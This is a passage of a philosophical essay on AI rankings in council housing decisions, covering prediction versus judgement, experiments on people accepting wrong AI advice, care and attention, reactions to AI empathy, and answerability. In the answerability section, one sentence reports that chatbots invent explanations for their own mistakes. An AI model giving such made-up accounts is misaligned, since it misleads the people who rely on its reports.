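*Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, popularised a division of labour in which machines supply inexpensive predictions and people supply judgement, which means working out how much each possible result is worth. In the housing case, the system would estimate the likely results and the officer would weigh them. The idea is attractive because a statistical system can compare a file with thousands of earlier ones, more than any officer could remember.

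Suppose the system estimates the risk that each household will become homeless within a year if it does not get the flat. The estimate is 30% for household A, the man on his own, and 20% for household B, the mother and her two children. Assume for now that the flat would remove the risk entirely.

| Measure | Household A (one person) | Household B (three people) | Who gets the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
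| Risk of homelessness | 30% | 20% | A |
| Expected number of people made homeless | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | B |

Both rankings use the same two predictions, but even if those predictions are perfectly accurate, the rankings differ because one counts households and the other counts people. The man's risk is one and a half times the family's, so the family ranks first if the council gives its three members more than one and a half times the weight of one person. A council that counts households can argue that each application deserves equal consideration and that a man should not lose a flat because he lives alone, while one that counts people can reply that it is worse for three people to be in a hostel than for one.

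Neither measure includes how much the flat would help. If the family's risk comes mainly from a debt they would still have after moving, the flat might reduce it only from 20% to 12%. The expected number of people saved from homelessness would then be 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 for the family and still 0.3 for the man, so a council that counts people should now choose him. The officer first hesitated because of the stairs and the damp, but the measures include these only to the extent that they make homelessness more likely.

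Whoever decided what the system should predict has therefore already made part of the judgement. Somebody also had to decide whether a man who sleeps on his sister's sofa counts as homeless, and how many months ahead the system should predict. If the supplier made these choices while building the system, the officer receives two numbers that look like plain facts about the households but depend on what the supplier thought important. She cannot discover this by weighing the numbers, however carefully she does it.

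### Choosing the measure in advance

Supporters of the division can accept all of this and reply that people should choose the measure openly and in advance. Councillors could debate whether to count households or people, try each measure on last year's applicants, hear objections from residents and publish the result. The machine would make its predictions only after people had made the judgement. This would be more consistent than leaving everything to the officer, who might count people in one case and households in another without noticing. The councillors would also choose before they knew which applicants would benefit.

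The reply shows that prediction need not conceal a judgement. Councillors can do much of the weighing early and in public, where they are easier to challenge than an officer alone with two files. But a published measure is a rule, and somebody still has to apply it and recognise when it fails. The councillors may never have considered a man who is certain to keep his home but cannot get into it. His score would be close to zero under either measure. An officer may notice the problem by reading his file, but the score alone gives the officer no reason to read it.

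Wood and Rebera give a military example of the same problem. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants who are lawful targets, yet miss facts that raise doubts about whether to attack them. They argue that designers cannot train a system on every factor that might bear on such a decision. They also argue that machines cannot match people's ability to respond to situations in ways that can't be reduced to rules. They reason that if anyone could write these abilities down, engineers would probably have built them into machines already.

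The second argument is weaker than the first. Learning systems pick up skills from examples without anyone writing down the rules, so a machine might acquire a skill even if it is hard to put into rules. A system could learn from old files which households experienced officers chose. It would then be predicting officers' judgements as well as homelessness, and the division between the machine's work and the person's would no longer hold.

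Even so, an accurate prediction of whom officers would choose does not establish whom they should choose. If past officers favoured polite applicants, an accurate system would reproduce the favouritism, so somebody has to decide whose choices are worth copying. *The Artificial Spectator*, a Cosmos Institute essay that draws on Adam Smith, makes the stronger claim that moral judgement requires imaginative work by the person who judges and cannot come from "the pattern of the crowd" alone. On that view, an officer who adopts the ranking has not judged, even if she would have chosen the same household herself. The difference may not matter to an applicant who gets the same flat either way, at least until something unusual about the case makes the ranking wrong.

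### Deciding whether one knows enough

When prediction is separated from judgement, the machine supplies the estimates and the person sets the weights, but this division does not specify who decides whether the estimates are good enough to act on. A person who has doubts can wait, ask someone or admit that she does not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer.

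The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, because when advice is good, people who stop saying "I don't know" may just be using a reliable source.

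In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment replaced it with wrong answers the researchers had recorded. In that experiment, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with access to the recorded answers declined 3%. The researchers counted a blank response or random typing as declining, but they counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

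The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. If *p* is a person's chance of being right, her expected gain from answering is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents. The gain is positive only when *p* is above one half, so anyone who thinks she is more likely to be wrong than right should decline. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

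| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

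The percentages of correct answers are out of all six questions, including any that people declined. Participants with AI therefore attempted more questions but got fewer right, which means the advice replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

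In the fourth experiment, when money was at stake, participants without AI were right in about 46% of the answers they gave, close to the break-even point of 50%. On these averages, they would lose about three cents over the six questions. Participants with AI were right in about 17% of the answers they gave and would lose about 36 cents.

Money helped a little. Participants who could lose money asked for advice less often (on 4.5 of six questions in the fourth experiment, compared with 5.3) and got more answers right when AI was available. In the fourth experiment they also declined to answer somewhat more often, with or without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this. The researchers conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to suspend judgement but not their capacity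 to do so. The results fit this conclusion, since a few cents restored part of the behaviour, but most of the gap remained and nobody knows whether larger stakes would close it.

The researchers also claim that the participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. This does not follow, because the participants, unlike the researchers, had little way to find out that it was wrong. Three leading commercial models often answered correctly when the researchers asked them the same questions, though all three were wrong about the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy. Someone used to such models therefore had some reason to expect a useful answer.

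The bad advice shows that even a poor answer can change whether people think they know enough. A person without AI has to ask herself whether she remembers the turtle. Once an answer is on the screen, she may ask only whether she has a reason to reject it, and if she has never seen the film, she has none. The housing officer is in a similar position when the system selects a household for her to approve. She could still say that nobody knows enough about the man's recovery, but the screen no longer prompts her to wonder about it.

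### Accepting a wrong answer

The experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions that participants could have answered by reasoning, unlike film trivia, which depends on memory. The three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample, and used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

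In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, correct advice | 71.0% |
| AI available, faulty advice | 31.5% |

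These figures include puzzles for which people had access to the chatbot but ignored it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers overall (77%, compared with 65% for those without it), although about half of its advice was wrong.

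Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator. Across the experiments, they classified as surrender 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer.

That percentage probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. Participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's faulty answers were the wrong answers that tempt people. Shaw and Nave would record surrender even if someone worked through a puzzle, reached the wrong answer herself and found that the chatbot agreed. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that faulty advice did harm, because it comes from comparing people with and without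 the chatbot.

The second experiment gave some participants only thirty seconds for each puzzle. Among those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under this limit was 71.3% with correct advice and 12.1% with faulty advice, compared with 32.6% for participants who faced the same limit on a puzzle without AI. Under time pressure, then, the quality of the advice made a large difference to accuracy. An officer with ninety seconds for each letting would have good reason to rely on the ranking and almost no chance of catching its mistakes.

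In the third experiment, some participants earned twenty cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. This suggests that people can become more selective without rejecting help altogether. The experiment combined money with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback would be harder than payment to reproduce in a housing office, where an officer rarely learns how a household she turned down would have fared in the flat.

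Shaw and Nave describe AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that this theory captures something important but has serious problems in its current form, and they defend a rival theory they call System 0. The accuracy figures do not depend on which theory is right.

People can also rely on machines too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 participants dealt with seven artificial advisers and made less use of the advice than they could have. Taking too little advice is also a failure of judgement. If an officer ignores an accurate warning that a family is about to lose its home, making the decision herself does not make it a better one.

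### From puzzles to moral questions

In both sets of experiments, the experimenters chose questions whose correct answers were already known. Participants did not have to notice that there was a question or weigh one person's interests against another's. The experiments are therefore evidence about estimating and about deciding whether one knows enough, but they provide no direct evidence about noticing or weighing. Shaw and Nave list moral judgement among the subjects that still need testing.

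The results still have some bearing on moral decisions, because moral decisions depend on facts. Whether the man has a sister with a spare room is a factual question, like the colour of a turtle, and an officer who has a ranking in front of her may not think to ask it. But the participants could answer "I don't know" and lose nothing, whereas the officer has to give the flat to somebody. Her equivalent is to delay the letting while she makes a telephone call, or to admit that the cases are too close and draw lots.

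People might also be more wary of machines when the question is moral. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) found such wariness, but much less of it among people who had read the advice. The study assigned 642 participants to three groups and used dilemmas that readers had sent to *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The first group saw only the dilemmas and preferred a human expert to an AI in 72.6% of choices. The second group read advice from both Appiah and GPT-4, with the sources named, and chose Appiah's as more useful in 53.2% of cases. The third group read the advice without knowing who had written it, and chose Appiah's in 46.3% of cases.

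Part of the drop between the first two groups may come from the wording, since the first group said whom they would rather ask and the second said which advice was more useful. All the participants were also imagining themselves in a stranger's position. Meincke and colleagues therefore measured what people think of moral advice, which may differ from what they do with it. Landes, Francis and Everett state their conclusion in the title of a 2026 article, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK trial with 2,302 participants, in which people acted on a chatbot's advice about their own lives, although it did not improve their well-being.

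It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that a ranking would make a housing officer less likely to notice how little she knows about the two households. Researchers could test this directly by giving officers files that lack something important, such as the man's prognosis, showing a ranking to half of them, and counting how many in each group ask for the missing information before they choose. The test would not require an agreed answer about who deserves the flat.

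## Care for the people a decision affects

An officer who cares how the man will manage is more likely to ask about his recovery than one who only wants to close the file. Care directs attention as well as feelings and actions, so it influences a decision early, when the officer is still identifying what to consider.

### What it is to care

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made caring a topic of its own in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982). He thought that a person who cares about something is invested in it, so that she gains when it does well and loses when it suffers. Because the investment lasts, it gives her aims that outlive her moods and helps settle which of her desires she acts on. It can also stop her from doing what she has decided to do. A mother may conclude that her child would be better off with another family and then find that her own love makes her unable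 to give the child up. Frankfurt called this kind of internal constraint volitional necessity.

A person can prefer something without caring about it. *The Reasons of Love*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of Frankfurt's later books, recounts his example of wanting an ice cream cone for the pleasure of eating it, which doesn't imply that he cares about eating it. Similarly, the officer may prefer that the family gets the flat but have forgotten them by lunchtime.

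On Frankfurt's account, caring requires some reflection, because a person who cares about something also wants to go on wanting it. Agnieszka Jaworska's *Caring and Internality* (2007) argues that caring requires much less, and describes it as a structure of emotions about the same object. Someone who cares about a person is glad when that person does well, sad when he does badly, afraid when something threatens him and relieved when the threat passes. A single pang of pity is not enough, but young children can have the whole structure. A three-year-old girl whose baby brother is ill may fret while he is feverish, cheer up when he eats and be furious with the nurse who gave him an injection, without any view about whether she ought to feel this way. Helm's *Freedom of the Heart* also gives emotions a central role in determining what people value, though philosophers dispute whether cares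 rest on judgements as well.

Caring is not always moral. Frankfurt allowed that someone might care a great deal about avoiding cracks in the pavement, although he thought this was a mistake. An officer with hundreds of applicants on her list cannot follow each one's fortunes as a sister would, but she can care about applicants in general, and this can make her curious about a particular man when she opens his file.

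Care is different from empathy, which is a response to what another person feels. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) divides empathy into recognising a feeling, sharing it and wanting to help. A con artist can be good at recognising a victim's feelings without caring about the victim. A nurse can care about an unconscious patient who has no feelings to share. Wanting to help is the closest of the three to care, but it may last only as long as the conversation.

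Care differs from benevolence, which is goodwill towards people in general. A man who gives a tenth of his salary to charity and never wonders who receives it is benevolent, and may do more good than the officer, but he isn't concerned about anyone in particular. Care also differs from the work of looking after someone. A care worker can wash a patient while thinking about her bus home, and a son who lives abroad can care deeply about a parent he never looks after.

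### Four phases of care

Many philosophers who write about the ethics of care use "care" to mean both concern for people and the work of caring for them. In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) describes care as a practice rather than sentimental attachment. He follows the political theorist Joan Tronto in dividing this practice into four phases.

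| Phase | What it takes | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Noticing a need | The officer notices that the man cannot reach his own front door |
| Caring for | Taking responsibility for it | She decides that it is her job to do something about it |
| Care giving | Meeting the need competently | She finds him a flat that he can get into |
| Care receiving | Finding out how the help was received | She rings a month later and learns that he cannot step into the bath |

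One person may carry out all four phases, or several people and machines may share them, and each phase can fail while the others go well. A neighbour may notice the stairs and assume that the hospital is dealing with them. A competent officer may meet the wrong need. Housing offices easily neglect the last phase, because they close the file once the home is let, and the next call about the bath goes to another department.

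Parks illustrates a failure of care with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors detected her about six seconds before the collision, but the software classified her in several different ways, and Uber had designed the car to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who was not paying enough attention. Parks concludes that the sensors detected the woman but nobody noticed a vulnerable person. This is true of the final seconds, but a car that braked for any large object would have saved her without identifying her as a person. The more important failure of care came earlier, when people decided that the car should rely on a bored driver.

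### Attention

The French philosopher Simone Weil placed attention at the centre of concern for others. In a 1942 essay on the use of school studies, she described attention as suspending one's own thoughts to be ready to receive what is present. She wrote that loving one's neighbour means being able to ask, "What are you going through?" She thought that very few people could attend to someone who is suffering, and that warmth and pity were no substitute.

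The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch took the idea from Weil and illustrated it in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife common, noisy and tiresomely childish, but always behaves perfectly towards her. Later she admits to herself that she may be snobbish and jealous, decides to look again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Her outward behaviour never changes, yet Murdoch thought she had been morally active all along. "I can only choose within the world I can see," Murdoch wrote, and attention over months and years determines much of what a person sees.

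In the housing case, suppose the officer telephones the man to check a date and asks how he has been coping. He says that the woman downstairs brings him dinner and comes up if his curtains are still closed at nine. The application form has boxes for his diagnosis, income and mobility, but none for this. Moving to the empty flat across town would spare him the stairs but take him away from the one person who would find him if he fell. A swap with the ground-floor tenant in his own building now looks much better, and the family could have the empty flat. The officer weighs everything as she did before, but she now has a fact that was missing, which she learned because she wanted to know how he was.

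A council should respond by adding a question about neighbours to the form, so that even an indifferent officer would have the fact. But somebody first had to notice that it mattered, and the next household will have some other peculiarity. A thorough officer who felt no concern might also have asked, out of professional pride or nosiness. Other motives can therefore lead an officer to such facts, though care may be the most dependable when nobody is checking and the telephone call will take twenty minutes.

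Caring attention can also mislead. In an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues reported in 1995, people heard an interview with a seriously ill girl and could then move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three quarters of those who had tried to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those who had tried to stay objective. The officer runs this risk once she has heard about the curtains, because she has not had a similar conversation with the mother. Murdoch wanted attention to be just as well as loving, which for an official means making both telephone calls.

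Software now directs much of what people attend to. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar describe directing one's attention well as a moral skill and ask how recommendation systems affect it. These programs fill a social media feed with whatever each user will probably engage with. Schuster and Lazar accept that they could help people find what matters among far too much information, but argue that current designs tend to interfere with attention to morally relevant things. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes their example of a person who clicks on headlines about how a 1990s star looks now but would prefer not to be so easily tempted, a preference that a program relying on her clicks cannot detect.

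Their argument concerns online platforms, but it also applies to a housing office whose system ranks files by which ones officers opened first in the past. Officers may have put off long files with handwritten letters, and the system would then put those files at the bottom for everyone. A better design would bring forward any file in which nobody has recorded how the applicant gets up the stairs.

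### Delegating the work without the concern

A person can delegate the work of care but not the concern, because caring about someone is a lasting pattern in one's own feelings, desires and attention. The officer can ask a colleague to telephone the man, but the colleague cannot be concerned on her behalf. If he becomes concerned about the man, that does not make her any more concerned than before.

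This is true but proves little by itself, since no one can delegate a sensation such as a headache either. It matters only if the person affected loses something when the work continues without the delegator's concern.

A parent who hires a nanny hands over most of the feeding, bathing and comforting. The parent can still care as much as before, and show it by asking about the day and changing the arrangement if the child seems unhappy. The nanny may come to love the child too, which gives the child another person who cares. But the nanny now notices much of what the parent would otherwise have noticed, such as the child's fear of the plughole. A parent who never asks about these things will still care about the child but will know the child less and less well.

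A hospital delegates part of the noticing to a machine when it puts sensors on patients that sound an alarm if their breathing or heart rate becomes dangerous. The monitor does not care about anyone, but a sensible patient would rather have it than rely on an affectionate nurse who looks in every four hours. Parks would call the monitor a "care prosthesis" as long as it extends what the staff can notice and do without replacing their relationship with the patient. The patient loses something only if the staff stop looking for what the monitor does not measure, such as the pain he hides while his daughter is visiting. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* makes a similar distinction about language. A system can acknowledge a patient's distress in suitable words, but when advice takes clinical judgement, the patient must be able to identify a professional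 responsible for it.

A letter of condolence is different because it is mainly meant to convey the sender's concern. Suppose a woman's colleague has lost her husband. If the woman thinks of her, cannot find the words and chooses a chatbot's draft because it fits what she feels, she has done roughly the same as someone choosing a printed card. If a program finds the death notice and sends the same letter in the woman's name, the widow will wrongly believe that the woman was thinking of her. Perry (2026), in *Empathy as a predictive signal*, proposes that empathy normally indicates how close someone is and how committed they will be in future, but becomes less informative when it takes little effort or is outsourced. The widow might reasonably take the letter to mean that she can ring the sender on a bad evening. The sender also misses the half hour she would have spent thinking about the widow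 if she had written the letter herself.

Decisions about a flat or a prison sentence seem closer to the hospital case, since people mainly need the right result from them, though Susienka (2026) disagrees in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that when judges and doctors have duties of care, a person whose life the decision will change deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them. She calls this recognition respect, meaning respect for someone as a person whose life matters, and argues that a machine fails to provide it even if human experts would have reached the same verdict. A right to a human decision would not guarantee this respect, however, because a judge can sentence his fortieth defendant of the day without looking up.

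### The case for good treatment without concern

Many people would say that a child with a cough needs a dry bedroom, whatever anybody feels about her. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) extends this thought to sympathy. It examines whether a machine's expressions of empathy make people feel understood and cared for, leaving aside whether the machine can have empathy. Human empathy is tiring, and people give more of it to their own group than to strangers. In the paper's informal tests, ChatGPT did not tire or favour one group over another. People also disclose more to a machine when they fear that a person would judge them. Inzlicht and colleagues make it an important condition that users know the sympathy comes from a machine.

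This argument is strong when someone can specify in advance what good treatment is. An applicant who rarely telephones, for example, should prefer a fair ranking to an officer who sympathises with whoever calls most often. The argument is weaker when needs change or nobody has described them, because good treatment then depends on someone continuing to look at what people need. It also doesn't settle whether people want concern for its own sake. Psychologists have tested that by varying who people think is sympathising with them.

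### The same sympathy with a different label

Matan Rubin and colleagues published the largest set of these experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) describes the design of the first study. Its 725 participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited sixty seconds for a reply. The researchers told some that another participant was writing the reply and the rest that an AI was, but GPT-4 wrote every reply, responding to what each participant had described.

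People who believed that a human had replied to them rated the reply as more empathic than people who believed that an AI had. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 60% of the time. Zhao repeated the study with a different model for a university course and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations among 272 participants, but her replication has not been peer reviewed. In her data, the human or AI label had a clear effect on whether people thought the sender shared their feelings and cared about them, but not on whether they felt understood.

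The label also matters when a machine only helps a human. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave people medical advice labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. Readers rated the "human" advice as more empathic than the "AI" advice by 0.27 standard deviations, and more empathic than the joint advice by 0.26. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, all participants talked to the same counselling chatbot. Those who believed it was human rated its support 7.12 on average, compared with 6.34 among those who knew it was a chatbot. The people who had believed it was human lowered their ratings after learning that it wasn't.

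Festor and colleagues found weaker effects. Their participants rated advice to someone facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, labelling the advice as human or AI made no reliable difference. In the second, with 500 participants and a more prominent label, advice labelled as human scored 0.26 standard deviations higher for quality and 0.21 higher for shared feeling. In both experiments, participants thought GPT-4's advice was better, whatever the label. The effects may have been smaller because these participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. Rubin's participants had just described their own troubles, and people may care more about whether anyone is concerned when the concern would be for them. The studies also measured empathy with different questions, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

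Most of these researchers assigned the source of the reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose the source and always labelled it truthfully. Participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and chose a reply from a human or an AI. In the fourth study, participants described situations from their own lives.

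| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human reply chosen | Lead of AI replies in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Second | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Third | 195 | Crisis responders and others selected for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Fourth | 148 | Paid online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

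The ratings are for overall quality in the first study and for empathy in the others. People somewhat preferred a human reply but rated the AI replies they received more highly, although the AI's lead was small when the human writers were good. They also thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) defends the view that people value empathy partly because it takes effort, and this finding is awkward for that view. Wenger and colleagues did find that people felt more cared for when they thought the writer had made an effort. But the student assistants, who each wrote forty replies to imaginary people, did not give the impression of having made one.

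None of these experiments compared a machine with someone who cared about the participant. Rubin's first study had no human sender, and in Wenger's studies the human writers were strangers carrying out a task. The experiments show that people value believing that a person is concerned for them, and that skilful wording can affect their ratings more than that belief does. A lie can produce the belief as well as the truth can, until the recipient finds out, as the people in the counselling study did. If the officer has a machine write to the man about the flat, he may well find the letter kinder than her own, but he will also assume that someone at the council knows about his stairs.

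## Answering for a decision

Suppose the family gets the flat, and the man rings the council to ask why he did not. The officer is answerable to him if he is entitled to ask and she owes him the reasons she thinks justified the choice. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) uses a widely accepted definition of this kind. The philosopher Angela Smith treats answerability as the only kind of moral responsibility.

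A person can be answerable without having a good answer. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, give the example of someone who hits another person without thinking. She has no reasons to offer but would recognise the other person's right to ask for them. People can even owe an answer for something they did not do. If you borrow a friend's car and a passing driver scrapes it while it is parked, your friend can expect you to tell her what happened and help her report it to the police. A neighbour who is merely curious can't expect the same.

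Giving reasons to justify a decision differs from explaining what caused it. Perhaps the officer chose the family because she was tired and opened their file first. That would be worth knowing, but she would not offer it as a justification. Kiener contrasts someone who answers for her conduct with an eyewitness, who only reports what happened.

Legal liability is exposure to a court's orders or penalties. Under strict liability, a court can convict a person or make her pay for what she did, regardless of her intent or how careful she was. Compensation also differs from answering for a decision, since an insurer could pay the man for a broken hip without anyone telling him why he was still living above those stairs. Transparency isn't enough either, because the council could publish the ranking program in full without anyone defending it to him.

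### What a full answer contains

If the officer had compared the files herself, she might tell the man that the younger child had been in hospital twice with chest problems. She might also acknowledge that he can hardly leave his home, and ask him to tell her if the problem is worse than his form shows. She would then have given the reasons she acted on, acknowledged the hardship the decision causes him, and shown that she is willing to change it.

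She has to give the reasons she acted on, because he asked why she decided as she did. If she chose the family because they had waited longer, the child's chest condition counts in favour of the letting but was not her reason for it.

Acknowledgement matters even when it adds no new facts. In Williams's lorry driver example, Kiener supposes that the child's family already know the driver was careful. He thinks they are still entitled to hear it from the driver. The man who loses a fair comparison has not been wronged, but he has gone without something he needed, and replying without acknowledging this treats him only as a case to be closed. If the officer lost his doctor's letter, she did wrong him and owes him an apology.

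If she is not ready to revise her judgment, she is only announcing it. The man may know something that changes the comparison, and he can correct her only if she is willing to listen. She cannot evict the family once they have moved in, but she can put him forward for the next ground-floor flat or change how she reads such forms. Vallor and Vierkant point out that some people who have been harmed have little interest in an explanation and would much rather have an apology, a remedy or a reform. A good answer therefore depends partly on what the person is asking for.

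### Four replies about a ranking

Now suppose the system selected the family and the officer approved the selection without knowing why they came first. She could reply to the man in several ways.

| Reply | Question it answers | Does it explain why he lost? |
|---|---|---|
| "The system said so" | What produced the decision? | It gives a cause but no justification |
| "I had good grounds to trust it" | Why did you rely on the system? | Only in general terms |
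| A rationale made up afterwards | What can someone say in favour of the decision? | It appears to, but misleadingly |
| An independent assessment that agrees | Is the result defensible? | It justifies the result, but may have played no part in the decision |

"The system said so" is true, but it gives the man no information about the merits of the two households and commits nobody to the claim that the family's need is greater. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a philosophical paper, statements always create commitments to other people that someone should bear, but nobody bears them when a chatbot makes the statement. If the officer tells the man in her own voice that the family needs the flat more, he can ask her to defend that claim, whereas if she only reports the ranking, she commits herself only to the claim that the system produced it.

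"I had good grounds to trust it" does answer why the officer relied on the system. People often rely on expertise they cannot reproduce. She may accept a consultant's letter about the man's mobility without being able to explain the state of his joints. But he can ask the consultant, whereas there may be nobody behind the ranking who considered his case. How good her answer is also depends on the grounds. The supplier's good reputation is a weak ground. A test on last year's applicants is a better one, especially if it included people just out of hospital, because it gives him some reason to think that the system handles cases like his, although he still does not learn what counted against him.

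The made-up rationale is tempting because it sounds like the answer he wanted. The officer opens the files after his call, notices the child's cough and tells him it was the reason. She may even believe it. Vallor and Vierkant cite evidence that people often don't know their true reasons and sincerely invent others, and they note that chatbots also invent explanations for their mistakes. One way to expose such a rationale is to ask what would happen if it turned out to be false. Suppose the man shows that the cough cleared up in the spring. If the officer would then look for another reason to defend the same letting, she was never really open to revising it.

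A colleague can make an independent assessment by reading both files without seeing the ranking. If she also chooses the family, she can give the man reasons she has weighed herself. Her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because with two households, a coin toss would match the system's choice half the time. Suppose the colleague and the system each pick the needier household in 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and they will be right in about 94% of those. If the system learned from the colleague's old files, however, they may make the same mistakes.

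The colleague can answer for the decision if she reads the files before the letting takes effect and can overturn it, because her reasons then become part of the decision. If she reads them a month later, she can say only whether the council would have been justified in choosing the family. The officer can also make that later assessment, provided she tells the man it is a fresh one.

She can therefore answer for using a ranking she cannot explain, and for a letting she has assessed herself, but not for the man's place in the ranking if nobody knows which facts produced it. This would hardly matter if the ranking only determined whose call she returned first, but he has lost a home he could get into.

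### Making oneself answerable

When a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly answerable for it, someone could volunteer to be. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring that they are, before or after the harm happens.

Kiener developed the idea in response to Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who had proposed that military commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. He objects that blame is fitting only when someone is at fault. Volunteering does not make a faultless commander blameworthy, and a commander who is at fault deserves blame even if he did not volunteer.

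An obligation to answer is different, because people can create obligations by declaring them, as they do when they make promises. If you promise to help a friend move house, he gains some authority over you, since you must turn up unless he lets you off. The philosopher David Owens argues that promises bind because people have an interest in this kind of authority. Kiener extends the argument to people who have suffered harm. They want someone to owe them an explanation and an apology, not just choose to give them, and they want to decide whether to insist. He restricts the power to take on this obligation to people who helped make or use the system, since a stranger's offer might seem like an insult or a distraction. Taking it on is usually optional, but it may be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully. An organisation could also make it a condition of certain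 jobs.

Critics reply that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing by announcing it. In his 2024 article, Kiener calls this the strongest objection to such views and answers it by arguing that some responsibility was there all along. On his newer account, a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

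He calls this strict moral answerability because a person can be answerable without having done anything wrong. The lorry driver meets both conditions. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made.

After a crash involving a driverless car, the engineers, testers, safety consultants and user may all meet the conditions for responsibility. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. But the victim cannot pursue everyone, and picking out one person arbitrarily would be unjust. Someone who steps forward solves this problem by giving the victim permission to hold that person answerable. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, brings the two ideas together with an account of apology.

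The choice may be less arbitrary than he suggests. He accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. A victim could then approach the company that sold the car before the consultant who wrote one page of its risk assessment.

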